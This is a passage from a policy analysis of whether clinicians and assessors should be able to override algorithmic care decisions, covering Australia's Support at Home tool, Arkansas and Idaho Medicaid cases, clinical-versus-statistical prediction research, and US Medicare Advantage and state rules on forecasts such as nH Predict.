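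It could also bring discretion back in a less visible form. That same month the department began showing assessors more about how their entries contribute to the level. An assessor who thinks a result is too low and knows which answers would raise it has some room, when the form is returned to her, to change "manages with difficulty" to "needs help". No one has documented assessors doing this. But an openly recorded override would at least leave a reason that an auditor could check, whereas a more generous answer looks like any other correction.

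In July the government announced that assessors would be able to refer results to the department if they thought them wrong. SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reported early that month that people were still angry after a government concession on the tool. Anderson later doubted that referral would be enough. On 16 October the government announced an enhanced review of certain decisions, and it expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. How much this helps will depend on what counts as exceptional and whether the department's reviewers may depart from the formula.

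### The attempts to restore an override

In early June 2026, the health minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month review of the tool, but it left out human oversight of Support at Home decisions, according to *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026). The opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Senator Anne Ruston, proposed a bill to restore that oversight. The bill would let assessors vary a result when their clinical judgement indicated that it was inaccurate (HelloCare, 2026). It would also require assessment notices to explain how the tool was used, and allow anyone assessed since November 2025 to ask for a new assessment.

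According to the petition mentioned above, the Senate has passed a bill to restore human control and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. This is a campaigner's account and needs confirmation from the parliamentary record.

In November 2026 the Senate committee examining Support at Home published an interim report with 19 recommendations. The committee urged an immediate change in the law to let people intervene during assessments, Head Topics reports. Its chair, the Greens senator Penny Allman-Payne, accused the government of rationing care. Ruston said the report supported the opposition's view that an algorithm should never make the final decision.

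The government has instead commissioned an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms. It expects to publish the report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027. If the reviewers compare the levels the algorithm assigns with independent clinical assessments of the same people, they could calculate an error rate, which Anderson's investigation did not provide.

The proposals differ on who could correct a result and when. The committee wants corrections to be possible during the assessment. Anderson would let the delegate, who reads the file before the decision, make them. The government prefers a separate review of exceptional cases by people who may never have met the applicant. That would make it easier to apply the same standard nationwide, but the applicant would have to wait for another official to look at her case.

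### Arkansas and Idaho

Two American states faced similar disputes over Medicaid, and in both the courts intervened.

In Arkansas, nurses used to assess disabled people at home and decide how many hours of help each should receive. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a set number of hours. Nurses still asked the assessment questions but could no longer adjust the hours. Help for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, fell from 56 hours a week to 32.

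Several people who had lost hours sued. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the cuts. It held that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed because the state's public notice had not properly disclosed the switch from nurses' discretion to the algorithm. A trial judge invalidated the rule in 2018, and the state introduced a different assessment system in 2019.

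Arkansas lost because of how it had adopted the rule. The court did not hold that nurses must be free to depart from an algorithm, and a state that gave proper notice could have adopted a similar rule. The lawsuit also exposed mistakes that the nurses had no power to correct. The software had mishandled cerebral palsy and diabetes, so some people had received fewer hours than the algorithm would have given them if it had been implemented correctly.

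Idaho used a formula to set yearly budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and in 2011 some of them learned that their budgets had dropped sharply. The state at first refused to reveal the formula, claiming it was a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld an order protecting these adults' budgets because their notices did not adequately explain the cuts.

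In 2016 the federal trial judge found that the state had built the formula on flawed data and that it was too unreliable to determine people's budgets, so using it violated their constitutional right to due process. Under a settlement the court approved in 2017, Idaho agreed to develop a new way of setting budgets, with input from the people affected.

Anderson found that the public had little chance to comment on the final version of a rule that removed professional discretion, as in Arkansas. People also received funding without being able to see how the state had calculated the amount, as in Idaho. The Idaho judge had evidence that the formula was unreliable, but nobody has yet published an equivalent test of the Australian one. The American rulings also rest on laws that do not apply in Australia, and an ombudsman can only recommend changes.

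### A visible rule and a powerless assessor

Plaintiffs suing over nH Predict have spent years seeking evidence that naviHealth's coordinators could not safely depart from the algorithm's forecast. In Australia, the equivalent restriction is written in the Rules and the assessment manual, so senators could question officials about it within months of the launch. Anderson could assess whether the law was reasonable without first proving that it constrained anyone. This openness also helped plaintiffs in Arkansas and Idaho, who could identify the state policy that had reduced their care and ask a court to stop it.

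A formal rule is harder to depart from in an individual case, however. A naviHealth coordinator who believes that a patient needs another week can approve it, though former employees say this may count against her at her next performance review. An Australian assessor who believes that the widow needs level 6 rather than level 4 has no power to assign it. She can recheck the answers and help the widow ask for a review, but if the answers are right, the widow goes home with level 4 while the review is pending.

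## Can it be right to stop clinicians overriding a prediction?

Australian officials defend their ban on overrides by pointing to assessors who gave similar people very different amounts of help. An insurer could defend strict use of a length-of-stay forecast in much the same way, and could add that nursing facilities earn more from longer stays. The argument runs as follows:

1. Clinicians judge like cases differently.
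2. Simple statistical rules often match or beat a clinician's unaided judgement.
3. Facilities have financial reasons to prolong stays.
4. Limits on clinicians' discretion can therefore make decisions fairer and cheaper.

Reasonable evidence supports the first three claims. The conclusion follows only if the formula predicts the outcome the decision is about, the clinician knows nothing important that the formula leaves out, and whoever sets the cutoff does not profit from setting it low.

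### Two psychiatrists and 21 factors

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois Parole Board. Two prison psychiatrists had sorted the men into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that the first psychiatrist was right for 30% of the men he expected to break parole, and the second for 51%. For the men they expected to succeed, the figures were 85% and 80%. The psychiatrists must have sorted the men differently, so a prisoner's chance of parole could depend on whose opinion the board trusted.

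The most striking evidence from care decisions is the gap between Australian jurisdictions in approvals of the highest level of help. American evidence is weaker. *Length of stay of post-acute care* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 242,955 stays in inpatient rehabilitation facilities. Region accounted for about 0.5% to 2% of the variation in length of stay that its model explained, and clinical condition for 90% or more. But by its measure of fit, the model explained only about 13% of the total variation among stroke patients and 6% among the others. The unexplained variation could reflect differences between clinicians or differences between patients that the records omit.

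### Why the formula usually wins

Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as whether he had held a job, and added up the points. With a cutoff of ten points, he was right for 86% of the men he expected to succeed and 51% of those he expected to fail. He equalled or beat both psychiatrists, and he made a prediction for every man.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered this and a dozen other studies in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether a formula or an experienced person predicts better when both have the same information and only a few outcomes are possible. He concluded that the formula would never be worse. Dawes reports the same advantage for numerical predictions, such as students' grades, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*.

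Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Recht reports that the formula led by at least five percentage points in 46% of their 136 comparisons, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and clinicians were clearly ahead in fewer than 6%.

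Recht argues that the scoring nearly guarantees this result. Suppose a forecaster must give the same prediction, *p*, to every patient with the same record, and a share *q* of those patients turn out to need more care. The Brier score penalises each prediction by its squared distance from the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The average penalty is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the best prediction is the group's rate. Of the 100 invented patients with a 16.6-day forecast, 38 still needed care on that date. Predicting 38% for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.236. A clinician who predicts 58% for half of them and 18% for the other half, on hunches that carry no information, also averages 38%, but the variation in her predictions raises her average penalty to 0.276. She can do better than the formula only if her hunches help her identify the patients who are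 slow to recover.

The evidence suggests that physicians and software predict length of stay about equally well. In *Predicting intensive care unit length of stay*, 65 physicians and a software package predicted the stays of 555 patients. The physicians' predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual stays and the software's 0.36, where 1 would be perfect. Both predicted poorly, but their predictions had a correlation of only 0.46 with each other, so they made different mistakes. By calculation from these figures, averaging the two on a common scale would raise the correlation with actual stays to about 0.41, which is a reason to use both rather than exclude either.

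### Money and the length of a stay

Traditional Medicare pays nursing facilities by the day and charges patients from day 21. *The impact of Medicare copayments for skilled nursing facilities* (Werner, Konetzka and colleagues, 2019) examined 5.6 million admissions from 2012 to 2016 and found that patients left on day 20 more often than on any other day. Staying another day would have cost them more than $150. Recovery does not depend on when the charge begins, so either some patients left too early or others had stayed longer than they needed to.

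To find out which, the researchers studied 291,134 admissions of patients who had already used some of their 20 free days on an earlier stay. A patient who has used ten reaches the daily charge on day 11 of the new stay, while one who has used two reaches it on day 19. If the two are otherwise alike, the difference in how long they stay comes from the charge, not their health. Each day that the charge cut from a stay raised the share of patients back in hospital within 30 days of leaving the facility by 0.9 percentage points. Medicare paid $396 less over the 90 days after the original hospital stay, but $179 more over the 90 days after the patient left the facility.

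These patients were sicker than most, with an average of 5.9 other illnesses compared with 3.6 among all admissions. The results for healthier people may differ. *First-dollar cost-sharing for skilled nursing facility care in medicare advantage plans* studied seven plans that began charging members from the first day. Nursing facility use fell by 87 days per 100 hospitalised members relative to similar plans. Days in hospital did not change significantly, so some of those nursing facility days were probably unnecessary.

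Facilities respond to payment as well. *The role of declining therapy volumes in skilled nursing facility outcomes* (Prusynski, Humbert and colleagues, 2026) found that therapy fell from 122 to 96.5 minutes a day after Medicare stopped paying more for extra minutes in October 2019, even before the pandemic began. The share of patients who went home and stayed out of institutions for 30 days rose by one percentage point, which suggests that much of the lost therapy had done little good. But the paper estimates that the loss of therapy by itself lowered this share by 4.3 points, and that other changes more than offset the harm. This estimate is reliable only if the study adjusted fully for illness, because patients too ill to exercise get less therapy and also do worse. The payment change affected minutes of therapy, so it is only indirect evidence about unnecessary days.

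### Do patients do worse when a plan pays for fewer days?

*Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* (Roy, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison, and began with 7.3 million hospital patients. Between 2015 and 2021, nursing facility stays shortened in both programmes, by 6.3 days more in Medicare Advantage. Over the 100 days after hospital, Medicare Advantage members were 1.5 percentage points less likely to be readmitted and 0.3 points less likely to die. They were also 2.7 points more likely to regain some independence in activities such as dressing and bathing.

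Because people choose their plans, a plan with healthier members could appear to provide better care in a direct comparison. Roy and colleagues used the growth of Medicare Advantage from 32% to 46% of beneficiaries over those six years. They estimated each person's chance of joining from age, illness, frailty and the local choice of plans. They used these estimates to identify people who would probably have been in traditional Medicare in 2015 but in Medicare Advantage by 2021. They then compared the change in that group's care with the change among people likely to be in traditional Medicare in both years. The matching was imperfect, since the Medicare Advantage group was 38% white in the 2015 sample and 72% white in the 2021 sample.

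Roy and colleagues also excluded anyone who had been in hospital, a nursing facility or home health care in the previous 100 days, while Werner and colleagues studied patients with a recent nursing facility stay. The two results are therefore compatible. Shorter stays may do no visible harm to most people leaving hospital but still lead to more readmissions among those who were recently in care.

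In *Postacute Care for Medicare Advantage Enrollees Who Switched to Traditional Medicare*, Huckfeldt, Shier and colleagues (2024) dealt with the problem of choice by studying a change that retirees had not asked for. Ohio had enrolled its retired public employees in a Humana plan. In 2016 it gave them an allowance to buy their own coverage, and three-quarters moved to traditional Medicare. The retirees' admissions to inpatient rehabilitation after a stroke or fracture rose by 9.7 percentage points relative to other Humana members, with no significant change in readmissions or deaths within 30 days. But with only 4,613 hospital stays, the estimated effect on deaths ranged from a decrease of 1.6 percentage points to an increase of 4, on a starting rate of 7.3%, so the study could have missed a serious difference. It also did not measure how well patients could function.

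The evidence on function is mixed. *Differences in Home Health Services and Outcomes* (Prusynski, D'Alonzo and colleagues, 2024) compared 285,000 home health patients and found that those in Medicare Advantage received care for less time and were less likely to improve in self-care and mobility. Roy and colleagues found more improvement among Medicare Advantage members receiving home health. The Roy study deserves more weight because it followed changes over time, while the 2024 study compared the two groups at one point and relied on adjusting for recorded differences.

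Insurers can probably pay for fewer days than traditional Medicare does without harming the average patient, but none of this research tests a limit on overrides. Medicare Advantage plans also use prior authorization, copayments and smaller networks of facilities, and Roy and colleagues say it is unclear which of these tools shortened the stays. Even if all the days cut were unnecessary, that would not show that a forecast had identified them.

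### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the classic example of a justified override. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should put his chance of going close to zero, despite the 90% rate.

The override works because the fact is rare enough to be missing from the table, easy to check, and almost certain to change the outcome. The patient whose intravenous medicine ran 16 days past naviHealth's forecast is a close match. A nurse's sense that a patient "seems frail" is a poor match because frailty is common in nursing facilities, the patient's scores probably reflect it already, and its effect on one stay is uncertain.

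If a clinician says that a patient is different, or that he is surer than usual, Meehl would count how often he had been right when he said so before, rather than simply let him have his way. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* suggests that the count could be disappointing. Therapists and a model predicted which patients would stop injuring themselves. The therapists were right 63% of the time and the model 67%, a difference that chance could explain. The therapists' confidence had no detectable relation to their accuracy, so allowing overrides only when a therapist felt sure would not have selected the correct ones. Asking the clinician to name a fact that somebody else can check might work better.

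Overrides can do more good than harm even if most of them are wrong. Suppose that ending a stay too soon does four times as much harm as paying for an extension the patient did not need. Extending stays past the forecast date then does more good than harm if more than one in five of the extended patients need the time (4p > 1 − p, where *p* is the share who do). Ending stays before the forecast date does so only if more than four in five of those decisions are right. A manager who judged both kinds of override by accuracy alone would forbid many useful extensions.

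### What an accurate forecast leaves open

Meehl compared predictions about outcomes that could later be checked, such as whether a parolee reoffended. Whether a patient needed daily skilled care on day 17 cannot be checked in the same way, because records show when patients left but not when their need ended. A formula could therefore predict the day of departure better than any nurse without having been shown to predict need, which is what Medicare asks about. Before applying Meehl's finding to need, researchers would have to test how well the formula predicts the results of a large set of independent clinical examinations.

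The claim about facilities' motives is also a weak argument for restricting overrides. It is a good reason to distrust a nursing home that asks for another week, but the insurer would be restricting its own care coordinator, who earns nothing from a longer stay. Limiting her discretion would remove the judgment of the one person reading the file who does not share the facility's motive and has often spoken to its staff.

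The insurer has the opposite conflict of interest. *Postacute Care Services Use and Outcomes* notes that being paid a fixed amount per member may encourage an insurer to limit how long care lasts. Even if coordinators have no discretion, someone still exercises it in choosing the formula and the cutoff.

The invented patients show how much that choice matters. Now suppose the facility keeps every patient until payment ends, as a sceptical insurer might fear. Someone has to decide how bad a day of missed care is compared with a day of unneeded care.

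| Relative weight of a missed day and an unneeded day | Cutoff with the lowest total cost |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 8.4 days |
| 1 to 1 | 13.9 days |
| 4 to 1 | 23 days |
| 9 to 1 | 30 days |

All four cutoffs come from the same forecast for the same patients, and each is the best cutoff under the measure its designer chose. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the way the choice of measure fixes the best decision in advance. A coordinator bound to the 8.4-day cutoff would treat like cases alike. Whether that is fair depends on whether the 1 to 4 weighting is defensible, which no test of predictive accuracy can show.

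### What happens when people depart from the prediction

Medicine has little direct evidence on whether overrides help. *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* compared a model's predictions with physicians' decisions on 1,986 patient-days in 2020. The predictions matched the decisions 84.5% of the time, mainly because on most days the patient stayed, as the model had predicted. Physicians discharged patients on 209 of the 1,986 patient-days, and the model had predicted a stay on 120 of those.

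Patients discharged against the model's prediction had about twice the risk of an adverse outcome within 72 hours of patients the model also predicted were ready (relative risk 2.23, 95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.9). The estimate at 48 hours was similar, but its interval (0.88 to 4.58) was also consistent with no difference. A warning from the model might therefore have helped. Requiring physicians to follow the model would have gone much further, blocking more than half of the discharges and forcing discharge on 187 days when the physician chose to keep the patient. Nobody knows how those patients would have fared. These disagreements count as overrides only where the physician knew the model's prediction.

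The extra risk appeared when doctors discharged patients sooner than the model predicted. Clinicians in *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay* were also too optimistic, typically predicting that emergency patients would leave in 2.6 days when discharge was 4.3 days away. On this evidence, a hospital should look most closely at decisions to discharge patients earlier than predicted. According to former staff, NaviHealth's managers instead questioned decisions to keep patients longer.

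Research on courts is less directly relevant to clinicians, but it helps distinguish good overrides from bad ones. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes one study in which judges followed a risk score's recommendations 70% of the time and another, of 62 judges, in which some did better than the algorithm. When researchers gave a machine-learning model more information about the cases, it got better at predicting the decisions of the judges who beat the algorithm and worse at predicting those of the weaker judges. The successful judges may have been responding to relevant facts that the others overlooked or misused. The sample is small, but if the pattern holds, a ban on overrides would improve the weaker judges' decisions and worsen those of the stronger judges.

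### Between free override and none

A programme can restrict clinicians' freedom to override the output without removing it entirely. Each arrangement below prevents some errors and allows others.

| Design | Error it reduces | Error it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | The formula misses a decisive fact | Clinicians treat like cases differently or act on hunches |
| Override with written reasons | Casual departures that nobody can check | Busy staff accept a wrong output to avoid the paperwork |
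| Second review | One clinician's mistake or bias | A reviewer who knows less about the patient refuses a sound override |
| Algorithm that may approve but never deny | Delay and wrongful refusal in straightforward cases | Unnecessary approvals, and wrongful denials by people in the remaining cases |
| Audit of override patterns | Persistent bias in one clinician or in the formula | Individual mistakes that the audit finds too late or never samples |
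| No override | Inconsistency between clinicians | Every case the formula gets wrong, even when the clinician can see why |

A complete ban on overrides is easiest to defend when the data entered are themselves the criteria for the decision. Recht's example is a tax credit with fixed thresholds for income and expenses, where an official's hunch about the applicant has no place. In decisions about care, a ban does more harm the longer it lasts. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades although they lose their value within years. Clinicians who only enter data may also lose the skill to notice this decline. If overrides are allowed and recorded, developers can use them to decide where to look for faults.

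Requiring written reasons works well in the broken-leg case, because a coordinator can cite a prescription or a wound in one line. But if she has to justify only the longer stays, she can avoid paperwork by choosing shorter ones. Requiring a clinical reason for either choice would remove that incentive, and would be consistent with Medicare's existing rule that a plan may not end care based on a prediction alone.

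Even a careful second reviewer can do net harm. Suppose coordinators ask to extend 20 stays, and 15 of the patients need the time. A supervisor who sees only the file refuses four of the five unnecessary extensions, but also three of the 15 necessary ones. She is right in 16 of the 20 cases. Yet if refusing a necessary extension does four times the harm of granting an unnecessary one, her four correct refusals prevent four units of harm and her three wrong ones cause 12. The review would work better if the extension took effect while she considered it, or if she had to speak to the patient's therapist before refusing.

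An algorithm that can only approve care limits the harm from a low forecast, because a patient whose care exceeds the forecast goes to a human reviewer. It protects the patient less if the reviewer takes the missing approval as a sign that she does not qualify, so a programme should check whether denials rise among the cases the algorithm passes on. An approve-only algorithm may also bring only modest benefits where cases are complex, as CVS's did in post-acute care.

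Audits come closest to what Meehl asked for, a count of how often clinicians are right when they depart from the formula. Auditors have to record what happened to the patients, since a manager cannot tell from the number of overrides alone whether a coordinator is careless or has unusually sick patients. They also need time to collect enough cases. If 18 of a coordinator's 30 overrides in a year prove right, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 78%, so a manager could not yet tell whether her judgement is better than chance. Pooling the overrides by reason would give an answer sooner and might show, for example, that extensions for intravenous treatment are nearly always justified while those for general weakness are not. Auditors would also need to sample cases where the coordinator accepted the forecast, because otherwise staff will learn that agreeing with it is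 the safest way to avoid scrutiny.

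## What do the rules require before an algorithm's output can affect coverage?

No US federal rule stops an insurer from using an algorithm to review a patient's care. The rules mainly govern denials, specifying the grounds an insurer may rely on, the records it must consider and the qualifications of the person who approves the denial. They do much less to control earlier steps, such as the choice of which day to review the stay.

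### The permitted grounds for a denial

The central provision for Medicare Advantage is 42 CFR 422.101, cited here from eCFR's *Subpart C—Benefits and Beneficiary Protections* as it stood in July 2026. To decide whether care is medically necessary, a plan must apply Medicare's coverage criteria and consider the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. It must also consider whether the care is reasonable and necessary under the Medicare statute and, where appropriate, involve its medical director. It may not deny a basic benefit based on a criterion that the section does not allow. The section contains no reference to algorithms, but its permitted criteria do not include the number of days similar patients stayed.

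An insurer could try to use a forecast as an internal coverage criterion, which is a rule that a plan writes for itself. Plans may write such rules only where Medicare's own criteria are "not fully established". For example, a plan may need extra detail to apply a general provision consistently, or Medicare may have no criteria for the service. The plan must publish the criterion with its evidence, sources and reasoning. The evidence must come from widely used treatment guidelines or from strong research, such as large randomised trials. A plan that adds detail to a general provision must also show that the clinical benefits are highly likely to outweigh any harm, including harm from delayed care.

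Suppose an insurer made it a rule to pay for rehabilitation after a hip repair only until the discharge date that nH Predict forecasts. Medicare already has detailed criteria for skilled nursing stays, so the insurer would first have to show that they needed supplementing. Under CMS's February 2024 memo, it would have to post the rule publicly and free of charge, and cite the original research rather than just name a vendor's product. It would also need evidence that stopping payment on the forecast date does patients more good than harm, which the model's accuracy alone would not show. No published study of nH Predict has tested this. UnitedHealth does not claim that the tool is a coverage criterion.

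CMS also told insurers that they may not use artificial intelligence to shift their published criteria over time. If developers retrain a model on records that include some stays that ended early because of its forecasts, an insurer that paid only for the predicted length of stay would tighten its coverage standard with each update, without publishing a new one.

### Ending a stay on a predicted date

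The memo's passage on length of stay sets two conditions for ending care. The first, that a plan may not end care on a prediction "alone", is weak, because an insurer could meet it by pointing to any other fact in the file, such as a good therapy session. The second is stricter. The plan must also reassess the patient and find that she no longer qualifies, so the forecast cannot fill a gap in the clinical evidence. Dr Clark, the invented physician who followed the forecast because she could not decide whether her patient still needed skilled care, would meet the first condition but probably not the second.

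Even a careful reassessment involves a short-term prediction. Because of the two-day notice period, a physician who examines the records on day 15 has to judge what the patient will need on day 17. The patient's recent progress is often enough to make that judgment. An estimate made at admission adds little by then, and it is not part of CMS's test.

CMS did not specify who must do the reassessment, how recent the records must be, or whether anyone has to see the patient. A medical director in another state who reads yesterday's therapy notes may therefore comply. The memo only explains existing rules, so CMS could withdraw it without the public consultation required to change a regulation. The duty to consider the patient's own history and notes would remain, but the explicit passage about predicted lengths of stay would no longer be in force.

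Using a forecast to choose a review date seems to fall within what the memo allows, since CMS accepts that software may "assist" in predicting the length of a stay. Yet of the ways nH Predict may affect coverage, this one has the best evidence. Patients could try to rely on another rule in the memo, which requires an approval for a course of treatment to remain valid for as long as the treatment is medically necessary. A plan that approves three days at a time may be undermining that rule. CMS has applied the rule to one situation in nursing facilities, barring plans from demanding a new authorization when a patient leaves and returns within three days. It has not limited how often a plan may review a continuous stay.

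The rules on admission are firmer. If a doctor orders care in a skilled nursing facility and the patient meets Medicare's criteria for it, the plan may not deny that care or redirect her to a different kind. It may offer home care as an alternative, but she can decline. A model's estimate that similar patients did well at home would not change these requirements.

### Who must review a denial

When a plan expects to refuse all or part of the care on grounds of medical necessity, section 422.566(d) requires a physician or "other appropriate health care professional" to review the decision before the plan issues it (FindLaw, *Organization determinations*). The reviewer must have a current, unrestricted licence and enough expertise, including knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria. CMS adds that the expertise must suit the service in question.

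The federal minimum is therefore less strict than naviHealth's stated practice, under which only physicians deny coverage. Approvals do not need this review, so a plan may let software approve requests and send the rest to people, as CVS planned to do.

The section does not set a minimum time for a review, list the documents a reviewer must open, or prevent the reviewer from seeing the forecast before forming a view. Section 422.101 fills part of this gap by requiring the decision to be based on the patient's history and notes. Dr Brown, who signed a batch of denials without opening the files, would have the right licence but could hardly show that he had considered the history or the notes.

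### The AI safeguards that CMS proposed and dropped

In late 2024 CMS proposed a rule specifically about artificial intelligence, which would have required Medicare Advantage plans to provide services equitably whether a decision came "from human or automated systems" (Federal Register, 2024). Its definition of an automated system covered any software that helps make a decision, including ordinary statistical models, so it would have included a length-of-stay forecast. CMS suggested that plans could comply by limiting the effect of biased data, regularly reviewing their systems for discrimination, and not using outputs with a known bias in a way that discriminates.

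CMS gave "expected utilization", the amount of care the software predicts a patient will use, as an example of an output that could carry such a bias. A predicted length of stay is a measure of expected utilization, and it can reflect the early departures of past patients who could not pay.

CMS announced in April 2025 that it would not finalise the proposal, according to its fact sheet *Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program* (2025). In *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*, Patil and Graham count the proposal among the safeguards on prior authorization that the new administration left out. In the final rule, CMS acknowledged "the broad interest in regulation of AI" and left open the possibility of future rules (quoted in Fierce Healthcare, *Medicare Advantage final rule excludes anti-obesity drug coverage under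 Medicare, Medicaid*).

Losing the proposal mattered less than it may appear, because CMS had called it a clarification of existing policy that would create no new burden, and plans remain responsible for the tools they license and the contractors they hire. The proposal was also about unequal treatment, so an insurer that ended every patient's stay on the forecast day, regardless of race, age or income, might have complied with it while breaking the rules on medical necessity.

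CMS had also proposed to define "internal coverage criteria" and tighten the rules on publishing them. According to the American Hospital Association (2025), the administration deferred those provisions until further rulemaking. The deferral drew less notice but may matter more for forecasts, because a clear definition could have settled when a tool that influences decisions counts as a criterion and so needs published evidence.

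In the 2025 rule, CMS confirmed that a decision made while a patient is receiving care is subject to the same notice and appeal requirements as one made beforehand. It also barred plans from reopening an approved inpatient hospital admission except for obvious error or fraud. That protection does not guarantee the length of a later nursing facility stay.

The 2027 rule moved further from the 2024 proposal. The summary in CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) includes no provision on AI. Each plan has a committee that reviews its policies on prior authorization and similar controls every year. CMS removed the requirements for that committee to include an expert in health equity, analyse each year whether the policies affect some groups differently, and publish the results. This will leave outsiders with one fewer source of evidence about who loses coverage.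 Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule* (2026) describes the rule's aims as broadly deregulatory and gives 1 January 2027 as the date most of it starts applying to coverage.

### How CMS checks compliance

In 2024, CMS used routine and narrower audits to test compliance with the new coverage rules, and expected to examine plans serving about 88% of Medicare Advantage members. It planned to have physicians reread denied requests to see whether the plan had applied Medicare's criteria. Auditors would also check that plans had published their internal criteria and that reviewers had suitable expertise. If a plan falls short, CMS can issue a notice or warning letter or require a corrective plan. More severe penalties include fining the plan or suspending its enrolment or marketing.

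By November 2024, the audits had revealed "common misunderstandings" of the rules, according to CMS's *Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program* (2024), and CMS intended to continue the audits into 2025. None of CMS's statements about the audits mentions a penalty over an algorithm. There may have been one that was not made public, but insurers have no known example of how CMS would apply the passage on predicted stays.

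An audit of denied requests works well for finding refusals that contradict the medical record, but less well for detecting a forecast's influence. Suppose physicians had followed the forecast in one of every 20 denials, always in close cases. A sample of 30 denials would include one or two of these on average, and the notes in each file could reasonably support either decision. To notice the pattern, an auditor would need the predicted dates, the dates of every review and the coordinators' performance targets.

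CMS was also preparing in 2024 to collect the reasons for individual decisions. According to KFF, the pilot that followed should lead to regular reporting from 2027. The reasons would help auditors identify plans that give the same explanation to very different patients. But plans will rarely give the algorithm's prediction as their reason, so CMS would still need to ask for it.

CMS now uses AI-assisted review in traditional Medicare too. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to end in December 2031. Technology companies review requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis, but not for nursing facility stays. CMS pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews avert, adjusted for the quality of its work, so the companies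 have a financial reason to refuse requests. Software can support the review, but only an appropriately licensed clinician may decide that a service does not meet Medicare's requirements. As in Medicare Advantage, this safeguard depends on how free the clinician is to disagree with the software.

### What the states forbid

California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, applies when a health plan or its contractor uses software to review whether care is medically necessary. The software must use the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, and may not base its determination "solely on a group dataset". It may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's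 history and circumstances first. Regulators may inspect the software.

Maryland's HB 820 sets similar limits and requires insurers to review their tools' performance at least quarterly. Nebraska's LB 77 prohibits reviewers from basing a denial solely on an algorithm. Texas's SB 815 goes further and bars using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly", though it allows such systems for administrative support and fraud detection. Arizona's HB 2175 regulates the physician instead. An insurer's medical director must review each medical necessity denial individually, exercise "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

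| Law | In force from | Main limit | Would it stop a physician from using a forecast in a close case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Software may not deny care or rely solely on group data | Probably not, if she considers the patient's records |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make a denial, even partly | Possibly, depending on what "partly" covers |
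| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not deny care or rely solely on group data | Probably not, if she considers the patient's records |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | An algorithm may not be the sole basis of a denial | No, if she has another reason |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | The medical director must judge each denial independently | Possibly, if the forecast settles the case for her |

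The ban on relying solely on group data may not rule out nH Predict. The tool compares a patient with a large database, and its estimate is only an average for similar patients. But it uses her own diagnosis, age and ability to function, so an insurer could argue that the result is based on her circumstances.

A ban on denial by software alone also resolves little when the insurer already employs physicians to sign denials, though it would prohibit a program from issuing refusals automatically. In the dispute over nH Predict, both sides accept that people are involved but disagree about what those people do. The Texas wording could cover more, because a forecast that changes a physician's decision has arguably made part of it. But a court could read "make" narrowly and conclude that the physician alone made the decision after receiving information from the software.

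These state laws also do not protect most of the patients in this dispute. The federal preemption clause that defeated most of the claims against UnitedHealth also largely exempts Medicare Advantage plans from them. The federal law on employee benefits largely exempts employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves from state insurance regulation. The state laws therefore apply mainly to insurance that individuals buy and to policies that employers buy from an insurer. People on those policies tend to be younger and less likely to need weeks in a nursing facility.

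In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not itself overturn any state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. States also have a stronger position in insurance than in most fields, because the McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945 generally protects their insurance laws from federal statutes that are not specifically about insurance. A law like Arizona's may be safer still, since it regulates how a physician reviews a denial, whether or not software is involved.

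### Device rules and discrimination rules

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease. A tool that an insurer uses only to make payment decisions ordinarily has no such purpose. Congress has also excluded some administrative software for health care facilities from the definition of a device, including programs that analyse past claims to predict future use of care. As a result, the FDA does not have to review the accuracy of an insurer's forecast before it affects coverage. A forecast sold to doctors as advice on when to discharge a patient would be more likely to count as a device.

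The federal ban on discrimination in health care probably covers insurers' tools. Under 45 CFR 92.210, an organisation that receives federal health funding may not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through a "patient care decision support tool". Since May 2025 it has also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Ross and Herman reported that nH Predict uses age.

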